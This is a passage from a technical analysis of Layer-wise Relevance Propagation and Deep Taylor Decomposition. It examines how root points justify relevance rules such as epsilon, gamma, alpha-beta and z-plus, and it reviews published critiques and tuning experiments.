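But this reply makes the argument depend on the model, which is too easy to fit. For any active neuron, we can define $c_k = R_k / a_k$, whatever rule produced $R_k$, so $a_k c_k$ equals the relevance at the actual activations by construction. The model is informative only if it also resembles the real relevance near the reference point, and the table above shows that it does not.

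Sixt and Landgraf remark that $c_k$ cannot be globally constant, because a different input can produce a completely different output and so a different amount of relevance. They allow that a local approximation could be correct if the reference point stays in the network's linear region. This is the right condition for LRP-0, where $c_k$ is a component of the gradient. It is not sufficient for the gamma rule, because $c_A$ fell from 1.33 to 0.92 while the search stayed within the region. It isn't necessary either, because a neuron's $\varphi_k$ falls to zero as the neuron approaches its hinge. As a result, $c_j$ does not jump when the search crosses the border, and a crossing by a weak neuron may hardly matter. A more direct test would recompute $c_k$ at the reference point and compare it with the value at the data. Samek and colleagues rely on the dilution argument instead, and Sixt and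 Landgraf compared the network's gradients.

Freezing $c_k$ can change the inputs' shares of relevance substantially, even when they still add up to the correct total. Suppose we divide neuron A's gamma relevance, 2.67, among the inputs by an expansion near the origin. The relevance model gives (2.67, 1.33, −1.33), which are the LRP-0 messages, while the real function $r_A$ gives (4.44, 1.33, −3.11). Both add up to 2.67, but the third input's negative share is more than twice as large with $r_A$. Raising that input weakens A and also strengthens B, which competes with A at the output and so lowers A's relevance a second time. The relevance model leaves out this second effect because it holds $c_A$ fixed.

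## Could any rule be written as an expansion at some point?

The derivations so far started from a reference point and arrived at a rule. One can also start from a rule and solve the message equation for the reference point, and this works for almost any rule.

### From messages to a point

Let $m_j$ be the messages that someone wants neuron $k$ to send, for whatever reason. An expansion at $\tilde a$ sends $(a_j - \tilde a_j)\, w_{jk} c_k$. Setting the two equal and solving for the point gives

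$$\tilde a_j = a_j - \frac{m_j}{w_{jk}\, c_k}$$

This works for every input with a non-zero weight. If an input's weight is zero, the slope is also zero, so the expansion assigns that input no relevance at any reference point. A rule can then be written as an expansion only if it also assigns that input no relevance.

The neuron's total at this point is

$$\sum_j \tilde a_j w_{jk} + b_k = a_k - \frac{1}{c_k} \sum_j m_j = \frac{R_k - \sum_j m_j}{c_k}$$

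If the messages add up to $R_k$, the total is zero and the point is a root on the hinge. If they add up to less (with $c_k$ positive), the point is on the active side and the missing relevance is the zero-order term, as with the epsilon rule. If they add up to more, the point is on the inactive side and the expansion fails, as happens with LRP-0 when the bias is negative.

So every rule that conserves relevance and assigns none to inputs of zero weight is a first-order Taylor expansion of the neuron at a root point. The result also follows from the line-search formula if we set $v_j = m_j / w_{jk}$. In their 2016 summary, Montavon and colleagues call the choice of root point "one degree of freedom", but for a neuron with $n$ inputs, a point on the hinge has $n - 1$ free coordinates, as many as a set of $n$ messages with a fixed sum.

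For the example neuron, with activations (2, 1, 1), weights (1, 1, −1) and a relevance of 2, some arbitrary rules have these points:

| Rule | Messages | Root point | In the domain? | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | (0.67, 0.67, 0.67) | (1.33, 0.33, 1.67) | yes | 1.15 |
| All to input 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | yes | 2 |
| All to input 2 | (0, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 1) | no | 2 |
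| All to input 3 | (0, 0, 2) | (2, 1, 3) | yes | 2 |

The 2015 paper by Montavon and colleagues describes two arbitrary heatmaps that count as consistent. One divides the relevance equally among the pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel. For this neuron, both are also Taylor expansions at roots inside the input domain. The equal division uses the nearest root, because the w-squared rule expands at that root and gives equal shares when all weights have the same size.

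Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, similarly worked backwards from a desired heatmap, but for a whole network. They trained a network on handwritten digits and made a second one that received the same images with a constant vector $m$ added to each. They changed the second network's first-layer biases to cancel the shift, so both networks had the same outputs and gradients and classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Explanations that use zero as their reference point still differed between the two. When $m$ was a picture of a checkered box, the box appeared in the heatmaps. They then drew a cat by hand and built a shift from it by first choosing the heatmap that gradient times input should produce.

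The shift is equivalent to changing the reference point, because measuring $x + m$ from zero is the same as measuring $x$ from $-m$. The shift that produces a desired heatmap $\hat s$ therefore solves the equation above with the network's gradient in place of $w_{jk} c_k$. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the reference point is a hyperparameter of the explanation, since the method does not determine it in advance. Their argument applies mainly to the input layer, where coding black as 0 or −1 is a convention. In a hidden layer, the ReLU makes zero mean that the neuron is off.

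### The rules that the table excludes

In their table of rules, Samek and colleagues mark two as having no DTD interpretation, though both can be written as expansions at some reference point. They are the alpha-beta rule, except at $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, and the flat rule, which gives every input the same share.

With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the example neuron sends the messages (2.67, 1.33, −2). The corresponding point is (−0.67, −0.33, −1), which is a proper root because the neuron's total there is −0.67 − 0.33 + 1 = 0. The expansion at this point gives exactly these messages, but a ReLU layer cannot produce any of the three activations because they are all negative.

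Without a bias, the point for a general $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is

$$\tilde a_j = a_j \Big(1 - \alpha\, \frac{P - N}{P}\Big) \text{ if } w_{jk} > 0, \qquad \tilde a_j = a_j \Big(1 - \beta\, \frac{P - N}{N}\Big) \text{ if } w_{jk} < 0$$

For $\beta \geq 0$, both brackets are non-negative exactly when $\beta P \leq \alpha N$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, this means $P \leq 2N$. At $P = 2N$, the root is the origin and the rule coincides with LRP-0. Raising the example neuron's third activation to 2 gives $P = 3$ and $N = 2$, and the root (0.67, 0.33, 1) is inside the domain. When inhibition is weak, the root falls outside the domain because the rule still assigns a fixed amount of negative relevance.

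If no inhibiting input is active, $N = 0$ and the second fraction of the rule is 0/0. A program that treats this fraction as zero sends out messages that total $2R_k$. The reference point is then $-a$, where the neuron is inactive, so no expansion of the neuron gives these messages.

For any fixed $\beta > 0$, some neuron has too little inhibition to satisfy the condition. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues requires $\beta \geq 0$, so only $\beta = 0$, the exception in the table, always stays inside the domain. The gamma rule satisfies the condition because it adapts to each neuron. In alpha-beta terms, it uses $\alpha = (1 + \gamma) P / D$ and $\beta = N / D$, where $D = (1 + \gamma) P - N$, so its negative relevance falls with the inhibition.

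The flat rule has the point

$$\tilde a_j = a_j - \frac{a_k}{n\, w_{jk}}$$

This point moves further from the data as the weight shrinks, and it does not exist when the weight is zero. If the example neuron's second weight is 0.1 instead of 1, its output is 1.1 and the second coordinate of the point is −2.67. In general, the point's coordinate for an input with a positive weight stays inside the domain only if that input contributes at least $1/n$ of the neuron's output.

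As printed in the table, the flat rule divides relevance among all neurons of the layer below. In a convolutional layer, most of these neurons have no connection to neuron $k$, and giving them relevance rules out any expansion. Samek and colleagues recommend the rule for highlighting a neuron's receptive field, the patch of the input it is connected to. Trained weights inside that patch are rarely exactly zero, so a suitable reference point usually exists.

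Stacking layers creates another obstacle for the flat rule. The rule assigns relevance to inactive neurons, but the relevance model $R_j = a_j c_j$ gives a neuron with zero activation no relevance, so the decomposition cannot continue below such a neuron. This does not matter if the flat rule passes relevance straight to the pixels, which is how Samek and colleagues describe its use.

Other Taylor frameworks accept rules that DTD excludes. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes each method by how it distributes the terms of a Taylor expansion, including joint terms such as $x_1^2 x_2$. Alpha-beta is one of the fourteen. A supporting input receives $\alpha$ times every term that involves it alone and a share of the joint terms in proportion to its exponent. It also receives part of the terms that involve only inhibiting inputs, even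 though it does not appear in them. This description holds for any $\alpha$, so having such a description does not show that a rule is good.

The same rule can also be read as a Taylor expansion at two different reference points. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) treats the epsilon rule on a ReLU network as an expansion of the whole network at zero, while DTD expands each neuron at its own point $\delta a$. The whole-network reading is exact only when $\varepsilon = 0$.

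### What the constraints exclude

Since the Taylor form excludes so little, the content of the theory must come from its conditions on the reference point. In DTD, the function should be zero at that point, and the point should lie in the input domain and be close to the data.

We can restate the domain condition in terms of messages. For positive $c_k$, the point has no negative coordinates exactly when

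$$m_j \leq a_j w_{jk} c_k \text{ if } w_{jk} > 0, \qquad m_j \geq a_j w_{jk} c_k \text{ if } w_{jk} < 0$$

The right-hand sides are the LRP-0 messages. So a supporting input can receive at most its LRP-0 message, and an inhibiting input cannot receive a message more negative than its LRP-0 message. The rule "all to input 2" in the table above fails because it assigns 2 to input 2, which contributes only 1 to the output.

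In one kind of layer, these conditions allow only one way to distribute the relevance. The network in the 2015 paper ends with a sum-pooling neuron, which adds up ReLU activations. Montavon and colleagues point out that the origin is its only non-negative root, so each input must receive its own activation as relevance. The distribution is also fixed for any neuron with all-positive weights and no bias. The LRP-0 messages there add up to $R_k$, and since no input may receive more than its LRP-0 message, none can receive less.

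Pixel values have an upper limit as well as a lower one, which makes their domain more restrictive. An expansion can assign all of a first-layer neuron's relevance to one pixel only if changing that pixel within its allowed range would switch the neuron off. A single pixel among hundreds rarely has that much influence, so for most first-layer neurons the domain excludes the rule "everything to the first pixel", which conservation and positivity alone would allow.

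Hidden activations have no upper limit in DTD, and this leaves a gap. Consider the mirror image of the z-plus rule, which pays only the inhibiting inputs:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^-}\, R_k$$

This is alpha-beta with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = -1$. Its root point keeps the supporting inputs unchanged and multiplies every inhibiting activation by $(P + b_k)/N$, which is more than 1 for an active neuron. As long as one inhibiting input is active, the root is inside the domain for any bias, whereas the z-plus root can leave the domain when the bias is positive. For a neuron with positive relevance, the messages are nonnegative and sum to $R_k$. Each contains the factor $a_j$, so the argument from nested sums applies in the same form, although the factor $c_j$ is less steady when $N$ is small.

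For the example neuron, the mirror rule assigns all the relevance to input 3, and its root is at a distance of 2. That is farther than the z-plus root, at 1.49, but closer than the origin, at 2.45. Preferring closer roots does not reliably rule out the mirror rule either. If the third weight is −2 and the third activation is 0.5, the contributions are still 2, 1 and −1, but the mirror rule's root is now (2, 1, 1.5), at a distance of 1, while the z-plus root is still 1.49 away.

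It is coherent to ask how much of the output is due to the inhibiting inputs not being stronger, and the mirror rule measures this. But it credits exactly the inputs that lower the output. The tutorial excludes the rule by requiring $\beta \geq 0$, a condition that does not come from a root point.

### When the reference point moves

Sixt and Landgraf found a further freedom in networks with several layers. Their Proposition 3 concerns the recursion that expands the real relevance functions. If $s_{jk}$ is the slope of neuron $k$'s relevance with respect to $a_j$, the slopes for the next step down are

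$$\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_i} = \sum_k s_{jk} \left( \mathbb{1}_{i = j} - \frac{\partial \tilde a_j^{(k)}}{\partial a_i} \right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{i=j}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The second term is the derivative of the reference point. It vanishes if the point stays put, which is the case of Proposition 2. Otherwise it changes the slopes for the next layer, and DTD says nothing about how the point should move. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that "any explanation could be justified" and that the theory is under-constrained.

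The small network used earlier shows how large an effect this term can have. Its inputs are (2, 1, 1), its hidden neurons are $a_A = x_1 + x_2 - x_3$ and $a_B = x_2 + x_3$, both equal to 2, and its output is $2a_A - a_B = 2$. For the output neuron, the root point (0.5, 1) gives A a relevance of 3 and B a relevance of −1. Now let the root point move along the hinge as $a_B$ changes, so that it equals $(s, 2s)$ with $s = 0.5 + q\,(a_B - 2)$. At the actual input $a_B = 2$, so the root point is (0.5, 1) for every $q$.

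One layer down, we expand the relevance functions of A and B at the roots found by searching toward the origin:

| q | Slopes of A's relevance | Distance of A's root from the data | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (2, 1.5, −2.5) | 2.45 | (4, 1, −3) |
| 0 | (2, 2, −2) | 1.84 | (3, 1, −2) |
| −1 | (2, 4, 0) | 0.92 | (1.5, 1, −0.5) |
| −3 | (2, 8, 4) | 0.46 | (0.75, 1, 0.25) |

A and B have the same relevances in every row, but the third input's relevance goes from −3 to 0.25. All the points are roots inside the input domain. Those for A and B also lie in the network's linear region, as Proposition 1 requires (in the first row, as a limit at the origin). Requiring the roots to be close does not help, because they get closer as the heatmap moves away from the first row's gradient heatmap. The three conditions restrict a point's position but not how it moves.

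If A and B shared one reference point in the input layer, $q$ would have no effect. Their relevances add up to the output for any nearby input, so their slopes add up to the network's gradient, and the extra terms cancel. DTD, however, gives each neuron its own reference point, so these terms need not cancel.

The charge that the choice of reference points allows "any explanation" is still too strong. Sixt and Landgraf infer it from Proposition 3, which is an identity, without constructing a reference point for every possible heatmap. If all the weights leaving an input are zero, for example, the relevance functions of the first hidden layer do not depend on that input, so no choice of reference points can produce a heatmap that gives that input relevance.

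The freedom in Proposition 3 also doesn't exist in LRP as people run it. The relevance model holds $c_k$ constant, so the program never differentiates a reference point, and $q$ has no effect. But the single-neuron result leads to nearly the same criticism without any derivatives. If one first-layer neuron has some relevance and non-zero weights to all the pixels, the other neurons can send any messages that conserve their relevance, and this neuron's messages can then make up the difference to any heatmap that sums to the output. Only the limits on pixel values restrict this.

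### A free parameter that still excludes

Montavon and colleagues, who developed DTD, wrote in 2015 that one cannot state explicitly everything a meaningful heatmap should satisfy, and that the choice of algorithm has to supply the rest. Their strategy, as they summarized it in 2016, is to start from a decomposition they regard as correct for a single neuron, then add domain constraints and layers while departing from it as little as possible. Samek and colleagues add that a designer can start from a domain and derive a rule for it, and that the rules therefore "no longer appear to be heuristically defined".

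The best defence is that LRP uses one formula for all neurons and all images, fixed before anyone sees a heatmap. A point built to produce a desired heatmap, like the one behind the cat, has to be computed anew for each image, which a user who commits to $\gamma = 0.25$ cannot do. This defence works against the objection that DTD can justify any individual explanation, but not against the objection that it can justify too many rules, because the mirror rule is also a single formula fixed in advance.

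Sixt and Landgraf contrast DTD with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Four axioms determine Shapley values uniquely, but DTD has no such result. Like DTD, integrated gradients leaves its reference point to the user. It averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, and Kindermans and colleagues found that its heatmaps, too, change with the choice of baseline. DTD is still informative with the reference point left open, because it predicts, before any experiment, that $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ will compare weakly inhibited neurons with impossible inputs, and that the gamma rule will not if there is no bias.

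Such exclusions are useful only if the excluded rules give worse heatmaps, and two cases suggest that they often may not. The rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ worked well on CaffeNet although its reference points can lie outside the domain. The z-plus rule meets the domain and root conditions at every neuron with a non-positive bias, yet its heatmaps can fail to reflect what the network decided. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple solids and applied this rule to 1000 cases. The heatmap for a wrong answer looked the same as the one for the right answer.

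## Do the stated criteria fix the rule and the values of epsilon and gamma?

Samek and colleagues claim that the Taylor account gives "a different perspective on how to choose propagation rules", and that the rules therefore stop looking heuristic. They do not claim that it yields a value for $\varepsilon$ or $\gamma$. Their first criterion is that a reference point should lie in the input domain, as those of LRP-0, LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma are supposed to. Their second is that it should lie close to the data, because a distant point is likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation and a nearer one puts the prediction in better context. On this account, LRP-0 is noisy because it uses the origin as the reference point for every neuron, and the epsilon and gamma rules are better because their reference points lie nearer to the data.

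### The advice for each layer

The 2019 chapter that introduced the gamma rule recommends LRP-0 for the layers near the output, the epsilon rule for the middle layers and the gamma rule for the lower layers. Samek and colleagues repeat this with small changes, using LRP-0 only at the very top of the network, the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the topmost convolutional layers, and the gamma or alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below.

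According to Sixt and Landgraf, the 2019 chapter justified this order by three "rather vague properties": the entanglement of activations, spurious variations and the spreading of relevance. Near the output, a neuron usually helps recognize several classes, which a rule close to the gradient can handle. In the middle, stacking many layers adds meaningless variation, which the epsilon rule filters out. Lower down, the gamma rule spreads relevance over a whole feature instead of scoring each pixel separately. Samek and colleagues explain that in a deep stack of convolutions it can be hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt the prediction. They find it more practical to give relevance to a group of pixels, and favoring positive contributions does this.

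These reasons concern networks and the people who read heatmaps. Neither Taylor criterion produces the same order of rules. All hidden layers of a ReLU network have the same input domain, so the domain criterion separates only the first layer from the rest and can't determine whether the epsilon rule belongs above the gamma rule. The closeness criterion would rule out LRP-0 everywhere, including the top layers where the advice is to use it.

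A defender could answer that a distant reference point does no harm near the output, because the function there is simple. This is plausible, since the relevance model is exact for the output neuron. But then the harm depends on how much the function changes between the data and the reference point, which distance alone does not determine.

The recommended rules also change with the task, even though the domain of a ReLU layer stays the same. Samek and colleagues report that the epsilon rule worked well on a convolutional network for text. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ (the z-plus rule) was not selective enough on typical image classifiers, but it worked very well for deciding which parts of a network to prune. They also suggest it as a first attempt for every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no parameter to set.

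### Which rule has the closest point?

For the example neuron, with activations (2, 1, 1) and weights (1, 1, −1), the following reference points all lie inside the domain:

| Rule | Reference point | Distance from the data | Relevance passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0, 0) | 2.45 | 2 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | (0.18, 0.09, 0.27) | 2.16 | 2 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 0.5 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.96 | 1.6 |
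| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) | 1.83 | 2 |
| z-plus | (0.67, 0.33, 1) | 1.49 | 2 |
| w-squared | (1.33, 0.33, 1.67) | 1.15 | 2 |

LRP-0 has the farthest reference point, as Samek and colleagues say. But LRP-$\epsilon$ and LRP-$\gamma$, which they defend as having close reference points, are in the middle of the table, and no finite $\gamma$ gives a closer reference point than z-plus.

The proof takes a few lines. In a neuron without a bias, the gamma search moves each input with a negative weight by $t a_j$ and each input with a positive weight by $(1 + \gamma)\, t a_j$, where

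$$t = \frac{P - N}{(1 + \gamma) P - N}, \qquad (1 + \gamma)\, t = \frac{P - N}{P - N/(1 + \gamma)}$$

Raising $\gamma$ increases both denominators, except that the second stays the same when $N = 0$. So as $\gamma$ grows, no input ends up farther from its actual value, and the total distance does not grow. Unless $N = 0$, the total distance falls toward that of the z-plus root without reaching it. A bias left out of the denominator changes only the numerator, so the proof also covers active neurons with a bias as long as $P > N$.

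A user who cares most about closeness would therefore choose z-plus over the gamma rule and have no $\gamma$ to set. Samek and colleagues describe the gamma root only as "relatively close" to the data and give no threshold. A threshold would determine $\gamma$. The gamma root covers the fraction $\gamma P / (\gamma P + a_k)$ of the way from the origin to the z-plus root, and because $a_k$ is at most $P$ in a bias-free neuron, this fraction is at least $\gamma / (1 + \gamma)$. To guarantee 90% for every neuron, a user needs $\gamma = 9$. The default of 0.25 in the two software libraries guarantees 20%, and the theory gives no reason to prefer 90%.

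### The nearest admissible root

The w-squared point is closer still, but in a hidden layer it falls outside the domain whenever any input has a positive weight and an activation of zero.

The nearest root inside the domain does exist, however, and it is unique when the bias is zero, because the non-negative part of the hinge is a convex set. It has the form

$$\tilde a_j = \max(0,\; a_j - \lambda w_{jk})$$

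where $\lambda$ is a positive number. A program can find it by raising $\lambda$ from zero until the neuron's total reaches zero, which is a search over one number. So if "close" means "as close as possible", the three criteria of DTD (a root, inside the domain, close to the data) do fix a single rule for a bias-free neuron. It coincides with the w-squared rule whenever the w-squared point is admissible, but in general it is none of the LRP rules above.

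Choosing the nearest admissible root is also a poor rule. With activations (3, 0, 1) and the same weights, the w-squared root is inadmissible. The nearest admissible root is (2, 0, 2), at distance 1.41, and its messages are (1, 0, 1). The z-plus root is (1, 0, 1), at distance 2, and its messages are (2, 0, 0). The nearest root therefore gives half the relevance to the third input, an input that lowers the neuron's output.

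This happens for every neuron with inhibiting inputs. Their activations are all higher at the nearest root, so each receives positive relevance, equal to $\lambda w_{jk}^2 c_k$. This includes inhibiting inputs with an activation of zero, and the decomposition could not continue below those, as with the flat rule.

Closeness also conflicts with another aim in the same chapter. Samek and colleagues say that scores in a faithful explanation should have meaningful signs, with a negative score marking a feature that contradicts the decision. Neither the nearest root nor the z-plus root ever produces a negative message from a neuron with positive relevance. The gamma rule's messages have the right signs because its root is farther away.

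### Closeness under the epsilon rule

For the epsilon rule, closeness costs relevance. Its reference point lies at the distance

$$\| a - \tilde a \| = \frac{a_k}{a_k + \varepsilon}\, \| a \|$$

and without a bias this same fraction is the share of the relevance that the neuron passes on. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the point for the example neuron is 20% closer than the origin, and the inputs receive 20% less relevance.

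The epsilon rule matches the distance of the z-plus root at $\varepsilon \approx 1.29$, where it passes on 61% of the relevance, whereas the z-plus rule passes on all of it at the same distance. The epsilon rule matches the distance of the nearest root at $\varepsilon \approx 2.24$, where it passes on 47%.

If the only aim were to keep the reference point close to the actual activations, the best $\varepsilon$ would be infinite, which would leave the heatmap blank. Leaving no relevance unexplained instead favors $\varepsilon = 0$ when there is no bias. Any value in between is a compromise, and the theory doesn't specify how much lost relevance to accept for a closer reference point.

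The gain in closeness is also smallest for the neurons with the largest outputs, whose reference points stay near the origin. If the heatmap becomes more stable, that is mainly because weak neurons pass on less relevance, which Samek and colleagues call a "sparsification effect". The slightly closer reference points of strong neurons contribute little to the stability.

### One epsilon, many values of delta

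The value $\varepsilon = 0.5$ means nothing until one knows the size of the activations. A ReLU network computes the same function if we multiply all the weights into a neuron, and its bias, by a positive number and divide all its outgoing weights by that number. LRP-0 and the gamma rule give the same heatmap before and after. The epsilon rule does not:

| Example neuron | Output | δ at ε = 0.5 | Share of relevance passed on |
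|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights × 10 | 20 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Original weights | 2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Incoming weights × 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 29% |

Two networks that give identical outputs for every input can therefore have different epsilon heatmaps. Within a single bias-free network, halving every input value also changes the pattern of the epsilon heatmap, because every activation halves and weak neurons lose a larger share of their relevance than strong ones. The LRP-0 and gamma heatmaps are halved but keep the same pattern.

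One remedy is to tie $\varepsilon$ to the size of the activations. Let $s$ be a typical size for the layer, such as the root mean square of its neurons' totals, and set $\varepsilon = \kappa s$ for some fixed $\kappa$. Then

$$\delta = \frac{\kappa}{a_k / s + \kappa}$$

With $\kappa = 0.25$, a neuron of typical output loses 20% of its relevance. A neuron with four times the typical output loses 6%, and one with a tenth of the typical output loses 71%. These fractions stay the same if we rescale the whole layer, so a given $\kappa$ has a comparable meaning in different layers and networks. Rescaling a single neuron still changes its $\delta$.

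Scaling $\varepsilon$ to each neuron separately removes the effect of the rule. If $\varepsilon_k = \kappa a_k$, then $\delta = \kappa / (1 + \kappa)$ for every neuron, and every message is the LRP-0 message divided by $1 + \kappa$. In a network without biases, this produces a fainter LRP-0 heatmap with the same noise.

Fixing $\delta$ at 0.2 for all neurons would therefore move every reference point 20% closer to the data without reducing noise. The epsilon rule reduces noise only because $\delta$ differs between neurons. In a bias-free network, $\varepsilon$ is the output at which a neuron loses exactly half its relevance. Choosing $\varepsilon$ therefore means deciding how weak a neuron must be before the explanation should disregard it, and the Taylor expansion is equally valid for every choice.

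### Reasons for a finite gamma

Since closeness always favours a larger $\gamma$, the case for stopping somewhere must rest on something else. The obvious candidate is negative evidence. Within one neuron, the ratio of negative to positive relevance under the gamma rule is

$$\frac{N}{(1 + \gamma)\, P}$$

compared with $N/P$ under LRP-0. In other words, $\gamma$ is a discount on counter-evidence. At $\gamma = 0.25$ an inhibiting contribution counts 80% as much as a supporting one of the same size, at $\gamma = 1$ half as much, and in the z-plus limit not at all. A user can reasonably have a view about that discount, for example because a doctor reading the heatmap wants to see the findings that speak against a diagnosis. But this view would come from the purpose of the explanation and not from the position of a root.

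There is also a technical reason to keep negative messages. Sixt and Landgraf recall a 2020 analysis by Sixt and others of rules whose messages are all positive. Under such a rule, each layer acts as a matrix with positive entries, and the product of many such matrices quickly approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of each other. The heatmap then has almost the same pattern whatever relevances enter at the top, so it hardly depends on the class being explained.

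A two-neuron layer shows the mechanism. Suppose each neuron sends 60% of its relevance to the input directly below it and 40% to the other. After one layer, a relevance of 1 becomes (0.6, 0.4) if it started at the first neuron and (0.4, 0.6) if it started at the second. After three layers, the results are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), which no reader could tell apart on a heatmap. Relevance need not average out this way when the messages have both signs.

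Using different rules in different layers partly solves the problem. Kohlbrenner and others proposed in 2020 to use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and z-plus in the convolutional ones, and found that the heatmap then changed with the class. Sixt and Landgraf object that this works because convolutions mix little information between distant parts of an image. In their example, the last convolutional layer outputs an 8-by-8 grid. The z-plus rule determines the pattern below that layer, and LRP-0 can only make each cell of the grid stronger or weaker. This is a better argument for choosing rules by layer than the argument from closeness, but it depends on the architecture and does not concern root points.

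A different criterion, also independent of Taylor expansions, leads back to large values. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied what happens when a user averages the heatmaps of many altered copies of an image, such as recoloured versions of a tissue slide. The wider the possible range of the relevance scores, the more copies the user needs for a reliable average. They bound this range for the gamma rule on the condition that $\gamma > 1$ and that, in the present notation,

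$$N < \sqrt{\gamma}\, P$$

for every neuron with at least one positive contribution. For a single layer that starts with a total relevance of 1, the positive scores then add up to at most $(1 + \gamma)/(1 + \gamma - \sqrt{\gamma})$ and the negative ones to no less than $-1/(\sqrt{\gamma} - 1)$. At $\gamma = 4$ these limits are 1.67 and −1. At $\gamma = 100$ they are 1.11 and −0.11, and because the required number of copies grows with the square of the range, the guarantee needs nearly five times fewer of them.

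For ReLU neurons without a bias, the condition adds nothing to $\gamma > 1$, because an active neuron always has $N < P$, so it can't be used to calculate $\gamma$ from the network. It matters for smoother activation functions, whose neurons can have a negative total and still pass on relevance. The common setting of 0.25 falls outside the result, but that does not make it unsafe, because the limits derived earlier for a single bias-free neuron, $1 + 1/\gamma$ and $1/\gamma$ times its relevance, also hold for small values. The bounds keep tightening as $\gamma$ grows, so making them as tight as possible also leads to z-plus, whose scores lie between 0 and 1 at any depth.

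Binder and colleagues consider it a strength that this last bound does not depend on the size of the network's weights, unlike those for the gradient and the epsilon rule. They use the same independence to explain why LRP heatmaps change little when a tester replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting from the top layer. Sixt and Landgraf regard that insensitivity as the method's main failure. A user who wants stable averages and a user who wants heatmaps that depend on the upper layers would therefore have reason to choose different values of $\gamma$.

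### The two verdicts

Sixt and Landgraf conclude that "no principled way to pick the roots and rules exists". They argue that the 2015 paper selected rules mainly by input domain, which leaves many possible roots, and that the later criteria are too vague to narrow them down. As evidence, they quote the 2019 chapter's advice to inspect the properties of the layers and "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". They infer that the choice is up to the user, who might pick any rule or root point.

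The inference goes further than the quotation, half of which is about inspecting the network. The verdict is also slightly too strong as a claim about the theory, because strict closeness does select one root per bias-free neuron. The theory still lacks a principle that selects the rules people actually use. The objection to asking the human is sound, because a reader can say which heatmap is easier to understand but not which one correctly describes the network. Sixt and Landgraf call the evaluation of explanations "inherently circular" for a related reason: if nobody understands the network, a strange heatmap may be a fault of the method or a true picture of a strange network.

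Samek and colleagues write that if explanation quality can be assessed objectively for a task, a user can try various combinations of rules and parameters and run a selection procedure to find the best. They present the number of adjustable parameters as an advantage because it lets the user fit the explanation to the application. The choice then depends on the quality measure, not on root points, and the Taylor account at most supplies the candidates. The measure itself needs to be justified, and they acknowledge that the field has no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation or of the axioms it should satisfy. They selected a rule by measured quality themselves, for the image-processing part of a network that answers questions about pictures. They chose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ because earlier tests had ranked it above a layer-by-layer mixture of the alpha-beta and epsilon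 rules.

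## What do comparisons and tuning experiments show?

The root-point account makes two rough predictions that can be checked against measurements of each rule's quality. First, rules whose reference points lie outside the input domain should do worse than rules whose points lie inside it, so alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ should do relatively poorly. Second, among rules whose points lie inside the domain, those with points closer to the input should do better. In a hidden layer without biases, z-plus should therefore do best, followed by the gamma rule (the larger $\gamma$, the better) and then LRP-0.

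### A search over alpha and epsilon

*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) used an optimizer to choose the LRP parameters for VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of trained weights, on ImageNet photographs. Each run applied either the alpha-beta or the epsilon rule throughout the network, but allowed a different parameter value in each layer. The optimizer could choose any $\alpha$ from 1 upward, with $\beta = \alpha - 1$, and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. It did not tune $\gamma$.

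The optimizer, CMA-ES, is an evolutionary strategy that draws candidate settings from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each one, and then moves and reshapes the distribution toward the best. Zhang and colleagues used 100 candidates per round, up to 300 rounds and a random batch of 64 images. They ran a separate search for each of three scores. Faithfulness is the correlation between the relevance of parts of the image and the change in the network's output when those parts are masked. Average sensitivity is how much a heatmap changes when a little random noise is added to the image, so lower is better. Sparseness measures how strongly the relevance concentrates on a few pixels.

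| Method | Faithfulness | Sparseness | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| LRP-epsilon, tuned | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, tuned | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.070 | 0.481 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.481 | 0.616 |

(Grad-CAM builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image.)

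The tuned alpha-beta rule improves on LRP-0 in all three scores. Zhang and colleagues write that it also beat the other methods on every metric, but LIME had a higher mean faithfulness, with a standard deviation almost as large as its mean.

The paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, yet it reports values of 1.46 and 2.24. Its printed formula for sparseness divides the sum of the absolute relevances by their Euclidean length. That ratio grows as a heatmap becomes more diffuse, but the paper treats higher values as sparser. The program evidently computed something other than these formulas, so the scores are useful for ranking at most.

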